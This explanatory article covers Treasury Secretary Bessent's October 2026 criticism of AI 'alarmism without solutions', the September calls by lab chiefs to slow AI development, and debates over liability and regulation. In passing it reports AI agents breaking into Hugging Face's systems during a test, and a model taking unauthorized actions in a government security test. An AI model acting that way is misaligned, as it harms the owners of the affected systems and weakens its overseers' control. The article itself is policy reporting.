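# Treasury Secretary Bessent's October 2026 criticism of AI alarmism without solutions

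## The calls to slow AI development in September 2026

In an interview published by the news site Axios on 3 October 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that alarmism without solutions from some of the artificial intelligence (AI) community is not leadership. In the previous month, the heads of the companies that build the most advanced AI models had called, nearly in unison, for slower development of those models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was the first to do so, and many readers thought Bessent was responding to him.

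Pringle (2026) reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that Bessent, the government's chief economic official, was stating the administration's position on AI in television interviews as AI companies headed for what could be record stock-market listings and the White House sought to keep the US lead over China.

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and in 2021 founded Anthropic, whose models are called Claude. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, are usually called labs. OpenAI and Anthropic are the best known. Others include Google, through its AI division Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of his rocket company SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI. The frontier models of 2026 write text and computer code, and they also work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

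AI agents had already caused alarm over the summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. Anthropic and OpenAI announced such break-ins about a week apart, and both said they were pausing some testing while they added monitoring.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. According to Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026), Coxon was 27 and had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of text. Coxon said he had spent three years in research at the two companies.

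Coxon accused them of caring more about beating each other, and their competitors abroad, than about safety. *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, quotes him as writing that they "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and "self-improving" means that AI systems build their own successors. Coxon added that some people who work on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. He also denied in advance that the posts were a marketing stunt. AI companies' warnings often meet that suspicion, because calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful.

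The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed with them, as did Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, who said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Around the same time, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years at no more than 10%. Hubinger called that risk "low", as Pringle noted, but two weeks later Bessent cited the 10% figure against the labs.

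On 10 September, Forlini (2026) criticized Coxon in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* for not answering the most essential question: what anybody is supposed to do about the danger. Bessent would raise the same objection in October. The objection has some force against Coxon's posts, which were an accusation and a warning. It applies less easily to Amodei, who published a plan two days later.

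### Amodei's essay and the replies

Amodei published that plan on Saturday 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay of about 3,800 words. Its central demand was that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Amodei called this pacing and distinguished it from a halt. Under pacing, labs would keep training models and progress would still seem fast, but capabilities would grow slowly enough for safety work to keep up.

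Amodei wrote that two things had changed his mind, neither of them Coxon's resignation. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building the next ones. He said this had drastically sped up progress since roughly the summer. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, which he thought could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He proposed three steps: outside safety assessors inside every lab, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for the others.

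*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives a timeline of the same-day replies to Amodei's essay. Amodei published the essay at 10 a.m. in Washington. An hour later Musk quoted it on X with the comment "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, gave the most guarded reply at 7 p.m., calling the direction correct but saying that the details still needed working through.

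Altman said in the same post that pacing had been "a primary topic" of discussion at OpenAI in the weeks before he agreed. *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call* (Gupta, 2026) quotes the post at more length. In an interview that came out that Saturday, Altman also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

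Some of the first reports overstated the event. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026), written that afternoon before Hassabis had posted, described three chief executives as calling for a global slowdown. Musk's three words did not commit SpaceXAI to anything specific, and Hassabis had endorsed only a direction. Berkowitz wrote that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, but added that it remained to be seen whether they agreed on what "slow" means.

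### Why the agreement was unusual

These companies seldom agree in public, and each has strong business reasons to go faster. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), another Associated Press report, pointed out that competition to build the more powerful model has driven much of the progress. The White House had endorsed that race. A lab that slows down alone risks losing customers and investors to the others. Anthropic and OpenAI were also both preparing to sell shares to the public, a time when chief executives normally talk up their companies' growth.

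Anthropic's lead made the request even odder. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, had had two profitable quarters in a row, and was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf, a critic of the industry, accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but thought it came second to commercial ambition, because Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", a test on which Altman did better.

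David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, was blunter. In a post late that Saturday night, which Berkowitz quoted, he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal would be exposed as "just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage, for example by getting the government to impose requirements that established companies can meet but newcomers cannot.

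The chiefs may also have had a more defensive motive. The congressional elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were pressing the Speaker to keep the House in session to act on AI, and Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. These motives don't settle whether the chiefs meant what they said, since a person can fear a technology and also see an advantage in saying so. Even Karpf believed Amodei's fear was real.

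### The 2023 letter and the July statement

An earlier call for a slowdown came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". According to the blog post *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), the signers wanted every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and to develop shared safety protocols. They also thought independent regulators were needed. Most of the prominent signers came from universities and companies other than the leading labs. Neither Altman nor Amodei signed, and the labs did not pause.

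Musk signed the 2023 letter, although Berkowitz stated that he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Both can be true only if the letter does not count as a call from the industry, and Musk had not yet launched xAI when he signed it. In September 2026 he called for a slowdown for the first time as the owner of a competing lab.

Amodei still thinks the 2023 letter was a mistake. In his essay, he questioned what anyone would have done with the extra time, since models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, which left little dangerous behavior to study. He compared studying them to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can examine and learn to correct, which makes a delay worthwhile. He also wanted slower development with no end date,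 whereas the 2023 signers wanted a full stop of fixed length above a fixed level of capability.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that deliberate pacing would need. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They were not asking anyone to slow down yet. They argued that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the means of slowing down together had to exist before the need arose. OpenAI responded that the world might have to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). By 12 September, Altman was describing the need as a current one.

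### Bill Gates's warning

The most quoted warning of the month came from outside the labs. On 25 September NBC released excerpts from an interview with Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, which it aired two days later on *Meet the Press*. Gates said that AI could already set off events that "cause a billion deaths". Scribner (2026), in *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"*, introduced this as a warning that AI could wipe out humanity, but Gates stopped short of that, adding that it is "pretty hard to get to 100%".

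Coxon feared AI that nobody can control, while Gates worried about people deliberately using AI to do harm, above all with biological weapons, which he considered the more imminent risk. On 29 September he told Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* that AI could already enable a bioterrorist to kill hundreds of millions of people. In *'A billion deaths'*, Osmonbekov (2026) contrasted these statements with what Gates wrote in July 2023, when he called the risks of AI real but manageable.

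Gates also proposed a different remedy: he wanted the government to make developers build in monitoring and safeguards, including records that let the authorities see how people use the models. A kill switch, which shuts a model down, would not be enough because it does not reveal what a user is planning. "No one thinks self-regulation is enough," Gates said, referring to safety rules that companies set and enforce on themselves. A government could impose the binding rules he wanted without slowing the development of new models. IANS's *AI could cause billion deaths* (2026) reported that the warning came during a dispute in Washington over whether to regulate advanced AI or to avoid any rule that might slow the United States in its race with China.

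### The position on 2 October

By the start of October, two labs had paused training on their own. Anthropic had temporarily stopped training some unreleased models before Amodei's essay, after one of its models took unauthorized actions in a British government security test. OpenAI had paused training for the second time in less than three months. Releases continued, however, including Claude Opus 5.5 in late September, Anthropic's first new model since the essay.

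Amodei wanted the government to require other frontier companies to accept outside assessors, as Anthropic had done. He also said that some forms of coordination among the labs were legally difficult without government support. Antitrust law is one obstacle because it restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety standards. But he told reporters that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting, according to ABC News.

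President Donald Trump, who had dismissed the fears as a hoax, rejected the calls. In a Truth Social post in the week after the essay, quoted by Pringle, he claimed that the government already had "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies and that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added that Amodei was pretending to be a "perfect little angel". Bessent gave the administration's answer to the labs on the business channel CNBC on 21 September, saying they "can slow down any time they want to". On 29 September, AI companies signed a voluntary safety pact with the White House, the Accord on Super Intelligence.

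## The interview of 3 October 2026 and how it was read

Bessent made the remark to Mike Allen, a co-founder of Axios, on the video interview program "The Axios Show", in the Treasury Building in Washington. Axios (2026) published the extended interview on the morning of Saturday 3 October. Its short summary lists the Iran war's effect on the cost of living, Bessent's reputation as a "volatile" Cabinet member, and the quote "I am the house", a boast he had aimed at bond investors in September, but does not mention AI. MarketWatch's *What Bessent is now saying after bond yields didn't stop rising* (2026) focused on his retreat from that boast ("I can't control the bond market"). Bessent commented on AI during a wide-ranging conversation, and it would be a mistake to parse his words like a prepared speech.

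Reports disagree about the day Bessent spoke. International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) dates the interview to Friday 2 October, two Chinese reports date it to Saturday, and MarketWatch dates it to Sunday. It must have been recorded by Friday afternoon, because Axios ran a first story from it then. That story, Brown's *Bessent compares Trump Accounts to the GI Bill* (2026), reported his praise for the investment accounts that the Treasury had just opened for more than 60 million children.

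Bessent also mentioned OpenAI's decision to shelve a new model after internal tests raised doubts about whether it would follow users' instructions. The Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (财联社) reported this remark in *贝森特驳斥“AI末日论”* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision on Monday 28 September, so the recording probably dates from the same week as the Accord.

Bessent was more involved in AI policy than his post as Treasury secretary would suggest. He had led the administration's talks with China on AI safety, and there was speculation that he would become its "AI czar", a newly created post. International Business Times still described him as a possible frontrunner on 3 October, but Trump had ruled him out on 25 September, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026).

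### How the sentence spread

"This alarmism without solutions by some of the AI community, that's not leadership," Bessent told Allen. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) credits this wording to Bloomberg.

Stan left out the first half of Bessent's sentence. International Business Times quoted it as "We have to be prepared for every occasion," which Bessent then contrasted with his complaint about alarmism. Cailian Press reported both halves, as did Мамров (2026) in *Глава Минфина США сравнил ИИ-компании с Ганнибалом Лектером*, an article for the website of Russia's state broadcaster. Mamrov also reported that Bessent thought the American system looked fairly healthy and that a catastrophe involving AI would be surprising. The whole passage is milder than the headlines, because Bessent considered a catastrophe unlikely but still wanted to prepare for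 one, and objected to people who raise the alarm without saying what to do.

Axios left the alarmism sentence out of its own article on the AI part of the interview. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) opens with Bessent's plan for the two governments to tell each other when something goes wrong with AI. It quotes his phrase "safe acceleration" and his advice that worried executives should slow down, but not his comparison of the executives to Hannibal Lecter. The video clip that accompanies the article probably included at least the Lecter comparison, since International Business Times quoted it a little over an hour after the article appeared and linked to the clip as its source.

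Bloomberg picked out the complaint and ran it under the headline "Bessent Says AI Industry Must Own Its Risks and Find Solutions". That afternoon, Stan put the complaint in a headline on the technology site The Next Web and linked to Brown's article, which does not contain the sentence. Russian and Chinese reports followed within a day.

Some translations made the remark harsher. The Chinese reports rendered "alarmism" with the idiom 危言耸听, which means scaring people with exaggerated talk. Cailian Press's version said that some people in AI only spread alarm and cannot come up with solutions, which criticizes the people, while Bessent's English criticized a kind of warning. Mamrov's version dropped the word "some", which extended the complaint to the AI community at large. The Russian state news agency TASS, as relayed by Vesti.az's *Бессент сравнил руководителей ИИ-компаний с Ганнибалом Лектером*,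 used a word closer to "panic-mongering".

### The question Bessent was answering

Bessent's other much-quoted line was "Well, then they should slow down." The meaning of "then" depends on what Allen had just asked, and the reports differ on the question and on which lab chiefs Bessent meant. One of the versions below comes from *美财长贝森特批评Anthropic、OpenAI等风险警告* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home).

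| Account | What "they should slow down" was a reply to | Lab chiefs mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Brown, for Axios | Executives' warnings that they could lose control of their models | None |
| Mamrov | Executives' warnings about the dangers of AI | None |
| Stan | Executives' calls for regulation | Amodei, Altman, Musk |
| Cailian Press | Executives' wish for government guardrails | Amodei |
| IT Home | Whether executives should slow down, given that they want regulation | Amodei, Altman, Musk |
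| Vesti.az, from TASS | Executives' calls for tighter control and slower development | None |

In Brown's version, Bessent takes the warning at face value. He treats an executive's fear of losing control of a model as a good reason to slow down and says to act on it, without bringing up regulation. In Stan's version, the executives have asked the government for rules, and the same words amount to a refusal because they leave the executives to restrain themselves. Amodei wants labs to slow down, so he could have welcomed the answer in Brown's version, but the one in Stan's version denies him the help he wanted from the government. In IT Home's version, Allen proposes slowing down and Bessent merely agrees, which makes his remark much less pointed.

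The rest of Bessent's answer fits Stan's version better than Brown's, although Brown ought to be the most reliable guide as a reporter for the outlet that recorded the interview. Bessent went on to compare the executives to a killer who begs others to stop him, which makes little sense unless the executives had asked somebody to stop them. He had also used much the same line before, while pressure for regulation was growing. Talk Radio 1190's *Treasury Sec. Scott Bessent Says AI Companies Can "Stop Any Time"* (2026) dates from 17 September, four days before he gave CNBC the same answer.

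The TASS account suggests a way to reconcile the two. In it, Bessent gave the "slow down" reply and the Lecter comparison in response to calls for tighter control and a slower pace, and the line about alarmism in response to the fear that AI could escape human control. If TASS has this right, Brown attached the first answer to the second subject. Allen may equally have put both subjects into one question, since Amodei had raised them together. None of these reports quotes Allen's question word for word, so they cannot show which happened, but the episode that Axios put on YouTube could.

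The TASS account also affects how to read the alarmism sentence. If Bessent was responding to fears of losing control of AI, he was criticizing people for how they warn about it, whether or not they want regulation.

### The Hannibal Lecter comparison

"I mean, it's kind of like Hannibal Lecter," Bessent said of the executives, according to International Business Times, referring to the serial killer in Thomas Harris's novels and the film *The Silence of the Lambs*. He then attributed a plea to Lecter, which reads "stop me before I kill again" in the Russian and Chinese translations. TASS noted that Bessent did not explain the comparison.

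His meaning is still fairly clear. The man in the comparison knows he is doing harm and could stop, but asks other people to make him. Cailian Press applied the comparison to chief executives who want the government to set guardrails for technology they are building themselves. The insult implies that asking for restraint does not make a person less responsible for what they do in the meantime. Bessent had told the labs in September that "we cannot absolve you of responsibility", a line Pringle put in the headline. In the Axios interview he said again that the people at the labs have to accept responsibility, and added that he thought they had "come around to that way of thinking, too".

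The comparison with a murderer is poor in one important respect, because the murders end when the murderer stops, whereas a lab's competitors can carry on building the same technology after it stops. Amodei wanted outside assessors in every frontier company, which is closer to "stop all of us" than to "stop me", and he had committed Anthropic to this without waiting for the government.

The comparison also seems to conflict with the complaint about alarmism. It only works if the danger is real, because nobody needs to stop a harmless man, while calling a warning alarmist suggests that the danger is exaggerated. Bessent could consistently say both if he meant that executives should act on their warnings if they believe them, though he finds the warnings overdone. That reading fits the word "then" in his reply and Mamrov's report that Bessent would find a catastrophe surprising.

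### Whom Bessent meant

Bessent does not name any person or company in the published quotations, but several outlets added names. After the quotation, Stan reminded readers of the September calls by Amodei, Altman and Musk, and of Gates's warning. International Business Times mentioned Amodei and Altman. IT Home went furthest, saying in its headline that Bessent criticized the risk warnings of "Anthropic, OpenAI" and others. Brown, reporting for Axios, named no executive.

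Bessent's wording suggests two groups. The people who "should slow down" must run labs, since nobody else can slow one down. That group certainly included Amodei, Altman and Musk. "Some of the AI community" is looser and could also include researchers, former employees and perhaps Gates. An outlet that names the same people for both phrases is assuming that the groups are the same.

Several facts suggest that Bessent had Amodei in mind in both places. Amodei had started the September debate. He had also warned about losing control of AI while asking the government to act, which is the combination the Lecter comparison mocks. Cailian Press used him as its example of an executive who wanted the government to step in. The 10% figure that Bessent had used against the labs in September came from Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher. Trump, whose position Bessent was defending, had already singled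 Amodei out for ridicule.

The words "without solutions" count against the reading that Bessent meant Amodei, who had published three steps. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him as writing that slowing down might gain a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. He wrote that spending this time on alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, "could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". Even IT Home, whose headline was about warnings without solutions, mentioned that he had proposed outside assessors. If Bessent meant Amodei, he either did not know of the plan or did not think it counted as a solution. The complaint fits Jacob Coxon's resignation posts much better.

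Bessent's earlier dealings with Anthropic do not suggest a grudge. In April he joined a White House meeting between Amodei and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff. The government was then fighting Anthropic in court, after the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) described the meeting as a possible sign of better relations. The Miami Herald carried a report that Bessent had praised Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software, as a revolutionary step that would keep the United States ahead of China. This is weak evidence, because he could admire the company's products and still dislike what its chief executive says about them, but it makes a personal attack less likely.

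On balance, the Lecter comparison and the advice to slow down were about Amodei and other lab chiefs. The sentence about alarmism may also have been about him, but nothing in its wording shows that.

### Senator Moreno's letter and the replies

Two days after the interview came out, Republican senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio made a similar complaint and did name Amodei. He wrote to Amodei on 5 October, ahead of Anthropic's expected stock-market listing, and accused him of an "alarmist approach". *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) quotes the letter, in which Moreno said he could not understand how Amodei could ask Americans to invest their savings in Anthropic while warning them that its product "could ultimately lead to their extinction". According to the letter, investors were discussing a valuation close to $2 trillion, about 42 times the company's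 revenue.

Moreno built his case from statements by people at Anthropic. He cited Coxon's resignation posts and Amodei's comment to CNN that he agreed with Coxon "on far more than I disagree with him". He also wrote that Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, and cited Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction. Stan gives that estimate as more than 10%, although earlier coverage gave 10% as the upper limit. Moreno concluded that Amodei's "instinct is to wreak havoc on the public SI discourse". SI stands for "super intelligence", the name Trump had ordered federal agencies to use for AI.

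Moreno's complaint overlaps with Bessent's, but he had a particular kind of solution in mind. He objected that Amodei's "panic-inducing commentary" did not tell Americans how AI could defend them against the threats Amodei described. He wanted Amodei to talk more about how AI could improve people's lives and strengthen national security. According to 李's article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*, Moreno also thought the country could deal with the risks of frontier AI without pausing development or giving up its technological lead. By that standard, Amodei's plan to slow down would not count as a solution. Bessent may have thought the same, but the letter is evidence only of Moreno's view. It also shows that by early October at least one Republican was willing to criticize Amodei by name for alarmism.

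None of the reports by Brown, Stan, Mamrov, Cailian Press or IT Home included a reply to Bessent from Amodei or Anthropic. Bessent had not named anyone, so no particular person had to answer him. Cailian Press reported his remarks alongside two other news items, neither of them a response. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had been making a similar case that AI needs no new laws and that companies should hold a product back until they are sure it is safe. David Robinson, a safety leader at OpenAI, announced on the Saturday that he was resigning because he thought the company was moving too fast to be sure its models would not do serious damage to society. Bessent had already recorded the interview, so he cannot have been referring to Robinson.

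On the Monday, the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal sent Bessent and other officials a letter that was not about the interview. They asked whether lobbying by technology companies had shaped the administration's AI policy. Li reported that they accused the administration of serving the interests of the industry's chief executives.

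## Bessent's case and what he proposed instead

Bessent gave most of his reasons before the Axios interview, in testimony to the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September and in the CNBC interview on 21 September. He never laid them out as a formal argument, but together they make a better case than the Hannibal Lecter comparison suggests.

### The argument from responsibility

Bessent's case starts with the labs' control over their models. A lab decides how fast to train its models, how to test them and when to release them, and its staff know more about them than any official does. Bessent assumed this when he told the labs they could slow down whenever they liked. He applied the same idea to the Hugging Face break-in, calling it the "responsibility of the OpenAI management", as Pringle reported. Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD yönetimi yapay zeka şirketlerine "sorumluluk kalkanı" sağlamayacak*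 (2026), an account of the same interview by Turkey's state news agency, quotes him as saying that people, not AI, are responsible.

Bessent then moved from control to liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026) reports that he told the committee the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Economists make much the same argument about accidents in general. A company that must pay for the damage its product does has a reason to spend money on prevention, and it usually knows better than a regulator how to spend that money. If the company keeps the profits while somebody else covers the losses, it will take too many risks.

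On CNBC, Bessent applied this to the warnings, asking viewers to imagine a lab's employee announcing a 10% chance of an "extinction-level event" while the lab asked the government to relieve it of liability. He called that "good business for them, bad business for the American people". The lab would go on selling a product that its own staff thought might be catastrophic, and the public would bear the losses if they were right. On this reasoning, a higher estimate of the danger strengthens the case for holding the lab accountable.

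By Bessent's reasoning, a lab that fears its own models should slow down, and its management can decide to do that without a law or treaty. This advice appeals to a government because no one in Washington has to judge how dangerous the models are.

The argument shares the weakness of the Lecter comparison, since a lab that slows down does not slow its competitors. Bessent also treated regulation and liability as alternatives, when a company can be subject to both. Carmakers have to meet federal safety standards, and they still pay when a defective car injures someone. The mandatory outside assessors that Amodei wanted would likewise leave each lab as liable as before. On CNBC, Bessent described the alternative to self-regulation as the government "going to take responsibility" for what the labs do, but inspecting a company does not make the government responsible for its actions.

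Refusing a liability shield also leaves existing law unchanged, and it is not obvious how much liability that law imposes. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that on 30 September Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri used a hearing to promote a planned bill that would make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. Hawley evidently thought that existing law did not settle the matter. His call for new rules put him at odds with the White House and much of his party, but Bessent's argument seems to require what Hawley wanted on liability. If liability is the best safeguard, it would help to ensure that a court would impose it after an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

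### What the labs had asked for

Bessent told the committee that the AI labs were asking for a liability exemption. Juan Vargas, a California Democrat, had asked him what the administration was doing about AI safety, and then asked him to say more about exemptions. Bessent answered that the labs must not get a "blank check on liability". According to Bessent, the labs wanted to slow down together but also said "please give us a waiver on liability".

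The closest thing to that request is in Amodei's essay, published three days earlier, which asked for a waiver from antitrust law. Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", a passage that *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (Wright, 2026) quotes at more length. The waiver would let competing labs discuss safety standards without risking an antitrust case. It would not protect Anthropic if one of its models injured somebody and the victim sued.

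Bessent's statement that creators should be liable for what they build and generate is about harm done by products. An antitrust waiver instead frees a company from lawsuits under one law, though a defender of Bessent could still call that a liability exemption. His separate objection to regulatory capture fits Amodei's request much better. He told the same committee that large labs must not get "regulatory capture because that will stop innovation", and Wright took him to mean that even a narrow waiver would lead to it. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, said on the same day that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of such requests. Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, had already accused the labs of stoking fear to justify a cartel. These are reasonable worries about companies that want to coordinate, but they have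 little to do with who pays for an accident.

OpenAI is the lab with a record on liability itself. In April 2026 *Wired* reported that the company supported an Illinois bill under which AI developers would not be liable for "critical harms" that their models caused, such as an incident that killed or badly injured at least 100 people. Wright compared this approach to social media companies' long-standing use of Section 230, a 1996 federal law that they invoke to avoid responsibility for what their users post. The Illinois bill comes close to the shield Bessent described, but it was a state bill, and OpenAI backed it about five months before the September debate.

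In September, OpenAI was asking for less than Amodei was. Neither Altman nor Chris Lehane, the company's global policy chief, saw a current need for an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks.

On CNBC Bessent said the labs had tried to get the shield "last week". FedScoop, Wright and Pringle do not name any lab that asked for a federal one that month. He seems to have combined an Anthropic researcher's 10% estimate, a waiver that Anthropic's chief executive wanted for another purpose, and an exemption that OpenAI had supported in Illinois in the spring, though no single company had said all of this. OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill gave the worry some basis, and a Treasury secretary might sensibly rule out a federal version before anyone proposed it. But there is poor evidence for what he told Congress, that the labs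 were asking for it at the time.

The error weakens his suggestion that the labs acted in bad faith, warning of disaster to make the public pay. His advice to slow down still holds, because it rests on the labs' control over their own models.

### Bessent's record since April

Bessent had taken the dangers of AI seriously for months before he complained of alarmism. In April he and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the chief executives of major banks at the Treasury to discuss Anthropic's Mythos. The model can find software weaknesses, which can help thieves as well as banks.

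Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* that financial institutions had warned that advanced models could leave critical infrastructure vulnerable, including the Federal Reserve systems that banks use to send each other money. The best known of these, Fedwire, carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026. Private alternatives could not handle all that traffic if Fedwire went down. Mueller's sources said these warnings led Bessent to seek a more active role in AI policy.

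By May, Bessent was clashing with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who advises the president on computer security, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026). Four officials and other people familiar with the matter, all speaking anonymously, said Bessent thought Cairncross was too slow to deal with the risks Mythos posed to the financial system and other critical infrastructure. The two also disagreed about who was responsible for those risks. They were working on an executive order on AI, which the White House delayed again on 21 May. Anonymous accounts of such disputes often favor one side, so this one may flatter Bessent, but it still suggests he thought the danger was real.

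He was calmer in public. On 14 May, during Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing, he told CNBC that the Treasury was working with the 11 largest banks to make sure they patched their software, and that smaller banks would follow. He expected similar leaps in capability from Google and OpenAI, and predicted a "smooth transition". He also called the three labs "very good partners" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Four months later, he accused them of trying to shift their liability onto the public.

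Mueller credited Bessent with steering the administration away from a hands-off approach in the months after April. Bessent helped shape the executive order, which by late June had set up a voluntary process for reviewing advanced models and put the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for software weaknesses. That week he told the Economic Club of New York that he thought about AI every day and was "one of the point people on our AI policy". He described the task as balancing innovation and safety in a way that would let the United States "maintain our lead" over China.

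Before his October remark, Bessent had himself privately raised an alarm about a specific danger that someone could act on, since a bank can patch its software. Extinction is a much vaguer threat, and a finance minister has no obvious way to address it. He may have objected more to alarm about threats on that scale than to alarm in general, though he didn't draw the distinction himself. He was also willing to talk about large leaps in AI's abilities. Revell (2026), in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, reported that in his September testimony he cited Mythos as a step toward artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.

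### "Safe acceleration" and voluntary reviews

"We want safe acceleration," Bessent told Axios. He had described the same aim in May as getting "the most innovation and the highest level of safety", and in June as a "proper equilibrium" between the two. "Safe acceleration" leaves open what should happen when speed and safety conflict, as Amodei believed they already did. Bessent wanted to let each lab decide how to handle that conflict, with the government watching and intervening if necessary.

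The government looks on through reviews under the executive order. Labs can submit advanced models for examination but are not required to. Bessent told Axios that the government still reserves the right to step in when a company pushes on in spite of worries about safety. Brown's article does not say what would count as pushing on or how the government would step in.

The government had already intervened in June, when, according to Mueller, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and its consumer version, Fable, over national security concerns. Both models went offline, and Anthropic had to negotiate with the administration to bring them back. Mueller also noted a report by *The Information* that the administration had asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model. So the government may set the pace for a lab that Bessent calls free to set its own. Export controls are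 an imprecise way to do this, since Congress designed them to keep technology from foreign buyers, not to judge whether a model is safe.

The reserved right is also in tension with the argument from responsibility. If responsibility goes with control, a government that reviews a model and could stop its release should bear some of the blame when it lets a dangerous one through. Bessent could fairly answer that a backstop is different from a manager, much as a bank examiner isn't answerable for every bad loan. But that answer would apply just as well to the mandatory assessors Amodei wanted, and it removes the main reason Bessent gave for refusing a larger government role.

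Voluntary reviews also have a practical limit, because a careless lab can decline a review that a worried lab would have every reason to accept. And a review shortly before release would come too late to prevent an accident like the one at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was still running its own tests. But the labs had cooperated so far, and the signing of the Accord a few days before the interview gave Bessent some reason to expect that to continue.

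### Resilience and defense

Bessent told Axios that the United States was in a "hard scramble to the frontier" and that "we really need to start worrying more about resilience and defense, too". This was the closest he came in the interview to Amodei's complaint, because he was admitting that the race had drawn attention away from safety. But Amodei wanted to slow the models down until protection caught up, while Bessent wanted to speed up the protection.

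Bessent could point to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the executive order had created and that the Treasury runs with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. When an AI model finds a flaw in widely used software, people have to confirm that the flaw is real, write a patch and get it to everyone who runs the program before an attacker with a similar model finds the same flaw. Gold Eagle coordinates the scanning, the checking and the distribution of patches. Bessent told the House committee that his mandate was the financial sector, and that he was using Gold Eagle to share what the banks had learned with other industries.

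He praised the largest banks for their "very good cybersecurity resilience". They are probably the easiest to secure, since they have money, skilled staff and regulators who insist on security. Many other operators of critical systems, such as small water utilities, have much less of all three.

This is a real solution to the threat of criminals using AI to attack software, and arguably the best one available, because it works no matter which country's model they use. But patching a bank's computers offers no protection from a biological weapon, which was Gates's chief worry, and little from a future model that its own developers can't control.

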